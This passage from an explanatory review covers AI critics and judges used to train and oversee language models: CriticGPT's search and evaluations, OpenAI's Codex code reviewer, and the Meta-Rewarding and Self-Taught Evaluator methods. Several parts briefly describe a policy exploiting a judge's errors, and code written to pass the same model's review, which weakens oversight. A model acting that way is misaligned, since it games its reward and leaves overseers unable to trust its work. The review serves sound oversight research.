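| Short | 2 | 1.6 | **1.8** | 2.6 | 3.6 |
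| Medium | 4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | **3.0** | 5.0 |
| Long | 6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 | **5.6** |

The medium critique has two more highlights than the short one and a reward score 0.6 points lower, so it ranks above the short one once the bonus exceeds 0.3 points per highlight. The long critique has two more highlights than the medium one and scores another 1.4 points lower, so it ranks above the medium one once the bonus exceeds 0.7.

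With a bonus of 0.5, the search chooses the medium critique over the short one, which has the highest reward score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the short critique's 0.6-point lead means that a rater would prefer it to the medium one about 65% of the time. Choosing the medium critique makes sense only if the developer wants more coverage than the contractors' ratings favored. Each highlight also adds the same bonus whether its comment identifies a serious bug or makes a false accusation, so only the reward score counts against false comments.

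McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the bonus, which gave critiques with an average of two, three, four and five highlights. Their standard version of CriticGPT averages four. They also ran the same search with ChatGPT writing the critiques and the critique reward model scoring them. ChatGPT writes more comments to begin with, and its averages were four to seven.

Reinforcement learning had made CriticGPT concise, so most independent samples would be short. Best-of-N selection, which the 2022 project used, would therefore be a poor way to get long critiques. Force Sampling Beam Search instead builds each new round on comments that have already scored well. It needs a reward model that can score both unfinished and finished critiques. The RLHF pipeline had already produced this model; DPO would not have trained a separate reward model.

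### Choosing how many false alarms to accept

The bonus lets a developer trade *recall*, the share of real bugs that the critic finds, against *precision*, the share of its claims that are true, without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues wanted critiques that would help people produce better training data for ChatGPT, but they did not know which balance of recall and precision would do this best. To find out, they would have had to collect data and train a model separately for each setting, which was too expensive.

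Maja Trębacz, one of CriticGPT's developers, later helped to work out a more explicit rule for another product. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer in OpenAI's coding system Codex. They credit CriticGPT with shaping their methods but write that it "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". For the Codex reviewer, they wanted comments that maximize

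P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment about a bug would save a programmer 60 minutes if correct, takes 5 minutes to check, and wastes another 10 if wrong. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. A comment about style that would save 4 minutes is not worth making even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes 5. CriticGPT's search would give both comments the same bonus, so only the reward model's score could distinguish them.

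Trębacz and colleagues prioritize precision in the reviewer that programmers see. They prioritize catching mistakes, and accept more false alarms, in the automated checks that supply rewards while a model learns to write code.

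## What the tests of CriticGPT showed

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on two sets of buggy code. In one, contractors had planted the bugs, and the developers had kept the examples out of training. The other contained ChatGPT's own incorrect programming answers. A labeler had already given each answer a low rating and pointed out a clear problem. CriticGPT's advantage over people was much larger on the planted bugs, so it matters which set a result comes from.

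| | Planted bugs | Previously detected bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the mistake | A contractor | ChatGPT |
| Difficulty for people | Harder to find | Easier to find |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| Similarity to CriticGPT's training data | Close | Less close |

To provide a human baseline, contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers also wrote critiques. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique and could run the code and look things up. Other contractors then compared critiques. They had a description of the known bug but didn't know who or what had written each critique. Unlike in training, nobody rated their own work.

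### Planted bugs

Raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. The published charts show such preferences as Elo scores, which are Bradley-Terry scores in different units. An 80% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points.

The models also caught many more of the planted bugs than human contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could surely beat the models. But the contractors were a fair sample of the people who supplied ChatGPT's training data, whom the models were meant to help.

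ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, also beat the contractors, so the comparison with people is little evidence of whether training on ratings of critiques worked. Testing that requires comparing CriticGPT with ChatGPT. The developers compared versions of the two with different amounts of pre-training, leaving out the search that lengthens CriticGPT's critiques. Across these models, raters substantially preferred CriticGPT's critiques, and CriticGPT missed far fewer planted bugs.

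Larger versions of ChatGPT also missed fewer bugs. Extrapolating from that trend, McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would need around 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT, though they call the extrapolation naive. The estimate applies only to planted bugs, which resemble CriticGPT's training data. For most of the project, the developers also measured progress mainly by the share of planted bugs caught. The estimate is good evidence that the training had a large effect on the task it targeted, but I would not expect the same multiple for other kinds of mistakes.

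### Bugs that people had already found

The advantage was smaller on ChatGPT's own mistakes. McAleese and colleagues give 69% intervals, which extend about one standard error on each side. The last column shows intervals about twice as wide, to approximate the usual 95% interval.

| Comparison | Win rate | 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a person alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58–67% |
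| Person with CriticGPT over a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 56–65% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 57–69% |

All three results are clearly above 50%. The difference between the first two is too small to show whether adding a person made the critiques better or worse overall.

The second result is that in 60% of comparisons, another contractor preferred the critique written with CriticGPT's help to the one written without it. OpenAI's announcement said that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That wording suggests that they judged the code more accurately, which the figure doesn't measure.

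One reason for the smaller advantage is probably that people do better on these bugs, since a labeler had already caught every one. Critics are most valuable for mistakes that ChatGPT makes and people overlook, but neither this set nor the planted bugs directly measure how well CriticGPT finds such mistakes. This set excludes them by design, and the planted bugs, though harder to find, did not come from ChatGPT.

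### Thoroughness and invented problems

On the previously detected bugs, people working with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, meaning they left out clear and severe problems less often. They also included more nitpicks and hallucinated problems. CriticGPT alone was about as comprehensive as these teams but made more spurious complaints, and ChatGPT made more still.

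The way the teams worked helps explain this. Contractors started with a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, and they kept or deleted comments more often than they reworded them or added their own. Deleting comments can remove false claims but does not make a critique more thorough. The teams' critiques still contained more invented problems than those written by people alone, so the contractors evidently left some false claims in.

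The settings of CriticGPT's search change how thorough its critiques are and how many false claims they contain. At the same level of thoroughness, teams of a person and CriticGPT invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone. This is the study's best evidence for keeping a person involved.

Without the search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suggest that this was because CriticGPT had become more cautious, making fewer claims but getting a larger share of them right, and had received less fine-tuning compute. They found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. This is a drawback of training on planted bugs, although the search made up for it in the overall results.

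The search does not explain all of CriticGPT's advantage. When the developers ran the search with ChatGPT writing the critiques, ChatGPT became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than the version of ChatGPT whose training length and settings were closer to its own. The critique data therefore seems to have helped with more than the kind of bug it mostly contained.

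### What the reference bugs contributed

Contractors agreed with each other much more about whether a critique mentioned a reference bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, though they agreed significantly more on planted bugs with a description than on poorly rated ChatGPT answers without one.

McAleese and colleagues conclude that a clearly identified bug gives raters something concrete to judge by. That is plausible, but the planted bugs were also more severe on average, and raters may find it easier to agree when one critique catches a serious bug and another misses it. Showing raters the same answers with and without descriptions of the bugs would separate these explanations.

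The developers also trained critics only on ratings of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did far worse on both planted and natural bugs. The developers suspect that inconsistent ratings had produced a poor reward model. The result supports planting bugs, but GPT-4 did the rating in this comparison, and the developers did not present human evaluations because the gap was so large. These critics may also have had much less training data, since altered code made up more than half of the answers in the full training set.

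### Answers that labelers had called flawless

Labelers had rated many of the answers in ChatGPT's training data "flawless". The developers ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large subset of these answers, most of which were not code. Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second labeler gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of the answers that the first had called flawless.

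The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so it does not establish a fourfold improvement. The overall rate depends on how many answers it flagged, which McAleese and colleagues do not report. If it flagged 250 of 1,000 answers rated flawless, contractors would have confirmed problems in 60, or 6% of the total, the same share that the second labelers found without help. If it flagged 800, they would have confirmed problems in 192, or about 19%.

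Even the lower number would be useful, because contractors would have found 60 faulty answers by reviewing 250 instead of 1,000. But the critic may have helped only by flagging answers that were more likely to be faulty, in which case labelers might have found many of the same problems without reading the critiques. One could test this by giving the flagged answers to another group of labelers without the critiques.

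This test also had no reference bug, so a contractor who believed a critique's false claim would have counted it as a discovery. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. Still, the result suggests that a critic trained mostly on code can find faults in other kinds of answers, and the developers report that it identified hundreds of them. They also found that reviewing the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first raised the share of critiques that found a real problem and lowered the share that invented one.

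### Competition problems, discriminators and the missing final test

Most of these experiments measure the quality of critiques. The developers also tested directly whether critiques help people choose the better of two answers. They sampled many ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming competition problems and used the problems' test suites to find pairs in which one solution passed and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Some also saw a model-written critique of each solution.

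The critiques helped slightly, but the improvement was not significant and could easily be chance. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little compute for the task, because ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a correct solution while the critic wrote only one critique of each solution. Another possible problem is that a critic asked to find faults may report them in both solutions, leaving the contractor with little evidence of which one works.

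The experiment used an early critic about the size of GPT-4, without the search, so it does not show that the final CriticGPT would have failed. It is still the study's most direct test of whether critiques improve human judgment, because test suites rather than anyone's opinion determined which choice was correct. OpenAI's 2022 project had a similar result when labelers compared summaries. In both projects, critics helped people list flaws but did not measurably help them choose between answers.

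Another experiment looked at problems that the models could detect but failed to report. It used discriminators, classifiers that the developers had trained to recognize altered code. If a discriminator's score captured what a model could detect in the code, critics should do badly where the discriminator was confidently wrong. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. In general, the scores did not predict a critic's success very well.

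This matters for the 2022 project's discriminator-critique gap, which uses discrimination to measure what a critic could in principle explain. CriticGPT's developers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to extract a model's knowledge. One possible reason is that a person checks the critic's guesses, as in 2022, but not the discriminator's. A small gap would therefore be poor evidence that a critic reports everything the model could detect.

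The largest omission is that nobody trained a new version of ChatGPT on ratings made with CriticGPT's help and compared it to one trained on ratings made without it. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal evaluation but found it too expensive. They assume instead that catching more bugs leads to better training data and so to a better model.

They also explain that this assumption could fail if critics remove some human biases but introduce others. In the `/safedir` sample, for example, CriticGPT objected to code that caught every type of error with one general handler. If it made that complaint about most programs and labelers usually accepted it, ChatGPT would learn to avoid general handlers even where they are sensible.

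The tests also covered a fairly narrow kind of work. The altered answers averaged about 400 tokens, none involved several files, and the developers did not study bugs spread across many lines. The training reduced the rates of nitpicks and hallucinated problems, but they remained quite high.

### OpenAI's later code reviewer

In June 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was beginning to bring models like CriticGPT into its labeling process. In September 2025, it released a more visible successor, GPT-5-Codex, a coding model with additional training in code review. Developers use it to check pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that experienced engineers rated its comments on open-source projects and found them less likely to be incorrect or unimportant.

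The code reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues studied can read the entire codebase and run programs, whereas CriticGPT saw only a question and a block of code. They found that giving GPT-5 these abilities helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, and that dedicated training improved the results further. They don't describe the reward used in that training, so we can't tell from the reviewer's success how much ratings of critiques contributed.

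They favor precision over recall because developers tend to bypass a slow or noisy tool. Users can change this balance through instructions, from reporting only the most certain and critical problems to reporting as many findings as possible.

Independent tests are broadly consistent with that choice. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, turned 234 comments by human reviewers into automatic tests, then had a coding agent revise the code using each tool's review. Codex wrote the fewest comments, 1.8 per pull request compared with 7.3 for Claude Code. Code revised using its reviews passed 20.1% of the tests, compared with 32.1% for Claude Code. Both tools scored 38.1% on the 42 tests that ran the code to check its behavior, but Codex fell behind on tests that inspected the source code for a particular change. The benchmark gives no credit for valid problems that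 the human reviewers had not raised, so it does not measure precision.

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) measured precision by checking whether developers acted on each suggestion. Codex ranked fifth of 15 tools for precision, at 66.1%, and was outside the top five for recall. Cubic had the highest precision and ranked third for recall, so high precision does not always require giving up so much recall. The paper discloses that two of its authors work for companies that sell competing reviewers.

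By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Trębacz and colleagues report that over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive and that, within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) found that developers on open-source Python projects marked 54.8% of 2,267 Codex comments as resolved, compared with 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot and 67.2% for Cursor.

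These figures only roughly measure whether comments are correct. Developers can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code, and some fix a problem without marking the comment as resolved. The tools also comment on different things. Functional defects made up 88.6% of Codex's resolved comments but only 18.1% of Copilot's, which more often concerned documentation or alternative approaches.

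Even the person who wrote the code can misjudge a comment on it. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz said she at first dismissed comments on her own code, then found after an hour of investigation that Codex was right. The experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate comments also had trouble judging comments on code they did not maintain. Checking a critique may still be easier than finding the bug, but for real software it can take much longer than running a short function on one list.

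The same underlying model reviews code and writes it for Codex, so it may miss its own mistakes, and it might learn to write code that passes its own review. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing reviews of human-written and Codex-written code. Code authors made changes after 53% of comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of comments on those written entirely by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar enough to suggest that oversight has not weakened much. In a separate test on code with known issues, however, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the issues in human-written code, and its performance on Codex-written code fell faster when it had less compute for reasoning.

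## Meta-Rewarding, where a model rates its own judgments

People rated the critiques used to train CriticGPT, but in Meta-Rewarding the model in training rates its own judgments. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, first posted in July 2024) describes a method in which a single model answers prompts, judges its own answers and then, as the meta-judge, compares its judgments. Each judgment is a short written justification followed by a score out of 5. The model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters.

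### Self-Rewarding, the method it extends

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy improves, so the reward model's mistakes can eventually limit the policy's progress. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, removed the separate reward model and had the policy score its own answers.

The developers first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a larger and older model, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The judging examples came from Open Assistant, a public data set in which people had ranked several answers to the same prompt. Because the data set had no written justifications, the developers had a model write judgments and kept those whose scores put the answers in the same order as people had.

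The model then went through two rounds of self-training. In each, it wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times, and DPO trained it to prefer the answer with the highest average score to the one with the lowest. The preference pairs contained only answers, so neither round trained the model's judging directly, but its judging still improved slightly. On held-out human rankings, it agreed with people on 78.7% of pairs before self-training, 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is itself a form of instruction following, so a model that follows instructions better also judges better. Fine-tuning on human-ranked examples had raised agreement much more, from 65.1% for a model fine-tuned only on answers to 78.7%.

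The average answer also grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552. Model judges tend to favor long answers, so a model trained on its own scores can learn to write longer answers that are no better.

Wu and colleagues thought the untrained judge was the main weakness of Self-Rewarding. If the answers improve but the judging does not, progress will soon stop, or the policy will learn to exploit the judge's errors. They kept the procedure and added training for the judge.

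### One round of training

Before the first round, the developers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the judging examples from Self-Rewarding. Each round then used 5,000 prompts.

1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt.
2. It writes eleven judgments of each answer, about 385,000 in all, and a program averages the scores.
3. The program pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one for each prompt.
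4. For each prompt, the program also finds the answer whose eleven scores vary the most.
5. The model compares the judgments of that answer two at a time. It reads the prompt, the answer, both judgments and the scoring rules, explains which judgment is more accurate and names a winner.
6. DPO trains the model on the pairs of answers and on pairs made of the best and worst judgments.

Suppose the model judges the function from the first section, which deletes items from a list while looping over it, twice. In one judgment it calls the function "relevant, clear and complete" and gives it a 5, while in the other it notes that the loop skips an item after each deletion and gives it a 2. A good meta-judge would prefer the second judgment, and training on that pair would push the judge toward checking how code behaves.

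Step 4 looks for cases like this, because a 5 and a 2 for the same answer can't both be right. But it can't find mistakes that the judge makes every time. If the judge missed the bug in all eleven judgments and gave the function a 5 each time, the scores would not vary, and the program would pick another answer.

The scoring rules may also limit what the judge learns. They give one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none specifically for correctness. The meta-judge applies the same rules when choosing the more accurate judgment.

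#### Keeping the answers short

To stop answers from growing longer, Wu and colleagues changed how the program pairs them in step 3. It now picks the shortest answer from a band of scores near the top as the preferred one, and the longest from a band near the bottom as the rejected one. A setting called ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how wide these bands are, and at 0 only the scores count. If the scores for a prompt run from 3.8 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.4, the top band includes answers that scored at least 4.4 and the bottom band those that scored at most 4.2.

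### From 110 comparisons to one pair of judgments

Eleven judgments form 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 pairs. Models often favor an option because of its position, so the meta-judge compares each pair in both orders, which makes 110 comparisons for each selected answer. With 5,000 prompts, one round can require 550,000 comparisons.

The program then gives less weight to wins in the position that the meta-judge favors:

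weight of a win in first place = wins in second place / all wins

weight of a win in second place = wins in first place / all wins

If the judgment shown first won 60 times and the one shown second won 40 times, a win in the first position counts 0.4 and a win in the second counts 0.6. Each position then contributes the same total, because 60 × 0.4 and 40 × 0.6 both equal 24.

A judgment that beats another in both orders earns 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 point. If the meta-judge picks the first judgment both times, each earns 0.4, so neither gains an advantage. Most of the protection against position bias therefore comes from swapping the order. The weights matter mainly when one comparison ends in a tie or produces no readable verdict.

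From these points, the program computes an Elo score for each of the eleven judgments. It looks for the scores ε that maximize

Σ B(m,n) · log[1 / (1 + exp(−(ε(m) − ε(n))))]

where B(m,n) is the number of points that judgment m earned against judgment n. This is the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use, but here it yields only eleven numbers for one answer and trains no network. Since every judgment meets every other, the ranking usually comes out close to a ranking by total points. The judgment with the highest Elo score becomes the preferred one in the DPO pair, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected one.

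The meta-judge also tended to prefer longer judgments. The developers discarded pairs whose winning judgment was longer than 1,100 characters in the first round or 1,000 in the second.

### Whether the answers improved

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers by GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for GPT-4's preference for long answers. Wu and colleagues also ran Self-Rewarding from the same starting model and added their method for keeping answers short.

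| Length-controlled win rate | Self-Rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| After the judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The rise from 22.9% to 39.4% is large for a model of this size, and the answers stayed at around 2,000 characters. Wu and colleagues also compare Meta-Rewarding with SPPO, a similar method that relies on a separate reward model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data. SPPO reached 38.8% starting from the same Llama model.

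However, Self-Rewarding reached 35.5% without training on judgments, so it accounts for about three-quarters of the rise. The advantage of training the judge was only 0.6 points after the third round. It grew to about four points in the fourth round, which did not train the judge.

The developers also used different length-control settings for the two methods. For Meta-Rewarding, they set ρ to 0.32 in the second and third rounds and 0.4 in the fourth. For Self-Rewarding, they left it at 0 for three rounds and then used 0.1. Raising ρ to 0.3 in the last round of Self-Rewarding increased the win rate only to 35.8%, so that change alone would not have closed the four-point gap. But they don't report a Self-Rewarding run with the same settings throughout, which would show how much of the gap came from the meta-judge.

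On Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts also judged by GPT-4, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and Self-Rewarding at 27.3%, down from 28.2% in its third round. The 95% intervals of about two points on each side overlap. Both methods clearly improved on the original model's 20.6%. The evidence is therefore strong that self-training helped, at least as judged by GPT-4, but weaker that the meta-judge added to the improvement.

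### Whether the judging improved

Wu and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with those of people and GPT-4. The human test used 580 ranked answers to 190 Open Assistant prompts. For the GPT-4 test, the judge scored seven answers to each prompt, all written by the original Llama model. GPT-4 then decided which was better, the judge's highest-scored answer or its lowest. Ties counted as half an agreement, so guessing would give about 50% agreement.

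| Agreement of the judge | With people: Self-Rewarding | With people: Meta-Rewarding | With GPT-4: Self-Rewarding | With GPT-4: Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 63.2% | 63.2% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Round 1 | 63.0% | 57.7% | 55.2% | 60.1% |
| Round 2 | 64.1% | 66.6% | 54.9% | 61.6% |
| Round 3 | 60.2% | 63.4% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 61.5% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

Agreement with people fell in the first round, peaked at 66.6% in the second and then returned to its starting level. The preprint, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), states that the improvement "is not sustained over later training iterations". It suggests that this is because the judge trained on the model's own answers, which had become less like the human answers in the test. It also lists limited improvement in judging answers by others as a weakness of the method. The version published in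 2025 has the same figures but omits both remarks and reports only a notable increase in correlation with human judgment.

The judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose in the third and fourth rounds, which trained the model only on answers. Agreement was no higher after the first two rounds than before them, although only those rounds trained the judge. Self-Rewarding, which never trained the judge, ended at practically the same level. This fits Yuan and colleagues' suggestion that judging improves as a by-product of better instruction following.

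Wu and colleagues emphasize that, excluding ties, Meta-Rewarding's judge scored 72.3% after the second round, 12 points higher than Self-Rewarding's 60.0%. But the judge had scored 73.5% before self-training began, so the difference arose because Self-Rewarding had made the judge worse. Judge training seems to have prevented a temporary decline, which could matter because the judge chooses the pairs for the next round.

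In another version of the GPT-4 test, GPT-4 chose the better answer in each of 170 pairs, and the judge was scored on how often it agreed. After the last round, the judge trained by Meta-Rewarding agreed 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original Llama model. A sample of 170 has a standard error of nearly four percentage points, so this difference is weak evidence of improvement. The judge improved on some tests in some rounds, but the results do not show that rating its own judgments made the model keep improving as a judge.

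### How the meta-judge drifted

The meta-judge's choices explain much of this. Between the first and second rounds, it came to choose between judgments almost entirely by the scores they gave and the order in which it read them.

| How often the meta-judge preferred | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment with the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| The first judgment, when the scores were equal | 47.8% | 87.8% |
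| The first judgment, when the scores differed | 41.1% | 56.2% |

In the second round, a short program could have reproduced most of these choices without reading the justifications, by picking the judgment with the higher score, or the first one if the scores were equal. For the buggy function, it would pick the careless judgment that gave a 5 over the one that found the bug and gave a 2.

Swapping the order of the two judgments cancels much of the position bias, but the method has no similar correction for the meta-judge's preference for higher scores. Choosing answers whose scores varied widely probably made this worse, because most comparisons then included a higher score to prefer. DPO then trained the judge to write judgments like the winners, which meant giving higher scores. The average score it gave the same set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. Since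 the judge and the meta-judge are the same network, a bias learned in one role could easily carry over to the other.

Generous scores are a problem because they can't exceed 5, and the closer they all get to it, the harder it is to tell good answers from slightly better ones. Without that limit they would be harmless, since the program only compares answers to the same prompt and adding half a point to all of them would change nothing. The judge partly compensated by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rules call for whole points. Wu and colleagues report that scores still reached the ceiling sooner, that the judge became less able to distinguish between answers, and that position bias hindered further improvement in the third round. They suggest scoring several aspects of an answer separately, or comparing answers directly, as possible remedies.

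The raters in CriticGPT's training knew which bug someone had planted and the critic didn't, but this meta-judge has no information that the judge lacks. It can catch a judgment that contradicts itself or ignores the rules, but it can't independently check whether the answer is good. In their survey, Silva and colleagues similarly argue that stacking model judges mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth.

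### Whether it works without human supervision

Wu and colleagues conclude that their results "strongly suggest the potential for self-improving models without human supervision". They acknowledge the judging examples as an exception. Nobody labeled new data during the four rounds, but people contributed to the result in several ways before and around them.

The starting model already followed instructions. The examples that taught it to judge had been filtered using human rankings, and those examples alone raised its AlpacaEval win rate by 2.6 points. A larger model, Llama 2 70B Chat, wrote the 20,000 prompts from examples that included human-written prompts. The developers settled on eleven judgments per answer because, according to the preprint, more did not improve the correlation with human judgments, so this choice also depended on human labels. For Self-Rewarding, Yuan and colleagues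 found that the judging examples were helpful but not strictly necessary. Running Meta-Rewarding without them would test the claim better.

The experiment also doesn't establish that the process can continue, as the word "self-improving" suggests. The judge trained on its own ratings in two of the four rounds, and by the second of those the meta-judge was doing little more than picking the judgment with the higher score. Four rounds are too few to show where the answers would have stopped improving.

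All three benchmarks of answer quality used GPT-4 as the judge, and the paper includes no human comparison of answers. A model judge may share preferences with the model that trained on its own ratings. Yuan and colleagues did run a human check of Self-Rewarding, comparing answers to 50 prompts themselves without knowing which model had written them. Their preferences agreed with GPT-4's, but the sample was small and the raters had developed the method.

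The results support the claim that a model that already follows instructions and has seen a small number of human-ranked examples can raise its win rate considerably by training on its own scores, without new human labels. They don't show that it can learn to judge well in the same way.

### Later work on self-judging

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for why self-training stalls. They ran Self-Rewarding on Llama 3.1-8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the preferred and rejected answers. Over four rounds, the difference between the scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's worst answers improved as the model did, and the two answers in each pair became more alike.

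Nearly identical answers weaken DPO, because a change that makes one answer more likely does almost the same for the other, so the training step shrinks toward zero. Even a perfect judge would not help much.

Wang and colleagues therefore take the two answers from different versions of the model. The rejected answer can come from the model as it was before self-training. To find better preferred answers, they train a temporary copy one step ahead and use its answers when the current model scores them higher. Two rounds of this method, which need about as much compute as four rounds of Self-Rewarding, reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for Self-Rewarding. These figures can't be compared with those for Meta-Rewarding because the starting model and training data were different. Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with Meta-Rewarding, so it remains unclear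 whether training the judge would improve results further when the two answers come from different versions of the model.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models (2025)* has the model score individual steps of a mathematical solution instead of whole answers. Both earlier methods improved the model's mathematical performance only slightly or not at all.

Other projects also trained the judge, but relied on something more reliable than its own opinion. Silva and colleagues describe 2024 work in which Trivedi and colleagues built pairs of judgments using known correct scores, a meta-judge or a majority vote. Training on these pairs improved both the judge's scores and its written reasoning, and the results were consistently better when one judgment in a pair was much better than the other. With known scores, researchers can select such pairs by how far each judgment is from the correct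 score.

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) reports steadier progress than Wu and colleagues found. An 11-billion-parameter judge of answers about images trained for four rounds on artificial pairs of answers. Its performance on two benchmarks rose by an average of 10% in the first round and about 3% in each later one. In a blind check of 20 examples, a person preferred the judge's later reasoning in 55% of cases and its earlier reasoning in 10%. The sample was very small, but the check covered the judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts.

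In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge trains alongside the model whose answers it scores, so that it keeps up with that model. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from the hard pairs, which test whether a judge prefers a polished answer to a correct one. Accuracy on these pairs rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell slightly. A policy could learn to exploit a judge that prefers polish to correctness.

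## Judges and critics rewarded for results instead of ratings

The meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding could drift because nothing outside the model corrected it. Developers can avoid this without going back to human raters by checking the results of a judgment or critique instead of having it rated. When they already know which of two answers is better, a program can check whether the judge picked it. To get critiques that improve answers, they can have a model revise an answer after reading a critique and check whether the revision is better.

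### Writing answers whose ranking is already known

Training a judge on its verdicts takes thousands of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, produced such pairs without asking people to compare answers. A model answers a user's request, then writes a slightly different request and answers that one too. The second answer is labeled the worse response to the user's request because it is a good answer to the altered request instead.

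Suppose a user asks for a function that returns a list without its negative numbers. The model might change the task to replacing negative numbers with zeros, then write code that does this correctly but isn't what the user asked for.

The developers started with 20,582 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. They trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct over several rounds to judge pairs of responses to these requests. In each round, a model wrote 15 judgments of every pair, each with reasoning and a verdict. A program discarded the judgments with the wrong verdict and kept one of the others at random, or dropped the pair if all 15 were wrong. The developers then fine-tuned the original Llama model to imitate the judgments that remained. Another model, Mixtral, wrote the judgments for the first round, and the judge trained in each round wrote them for the following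 one.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 88.3% in five rounds. The same Llama model reached 85.6% when trained on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human annotations. Most of the rise came from difficult chat questions (58.9% to 84.2%) and safety (69.2% to 91.5%). Accuracy on reasoning rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, although the developers had selected requests that involved reasoning. The judge trained on human annotations reached 86.7% on reasoning.

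One likely explanation is that a good answer to a different question doesn't have to contain faulty reasoning. In a separate experiment, the developers trained the judge on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school math problems. This raised its accuracy on reasoning to 83.0% but did not change its accuracy on difficult chat questions. The judge seems to learn mainly about the kind of difference in its training pairs, much as CriticGPT learned most about the kinds of bugs that contractors planted.

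The improvement was also much smaller on other tests. Agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later compared a 70-billion-parameter Self-Taught judge with Llama-3.3-70B, a general model of the same size. The judge was six percentage points ahead on RewardBench, one point ahead on RM-Bench, and nearly tied with Llama-3.3 on the other two benchmarks. This comparison doesn't measure what the training added, because Llama-3.3 is newer than the model Wang, Kulikov and colleagues started from, but it does suggest that RewardBench alone gives too favorable a picture.

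Human users still contributed to the method by writing the original requests. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many methods of this kind also keep a supervised starting point or a human-designed judging format.

### J1 and reinforcement learning on verdicts

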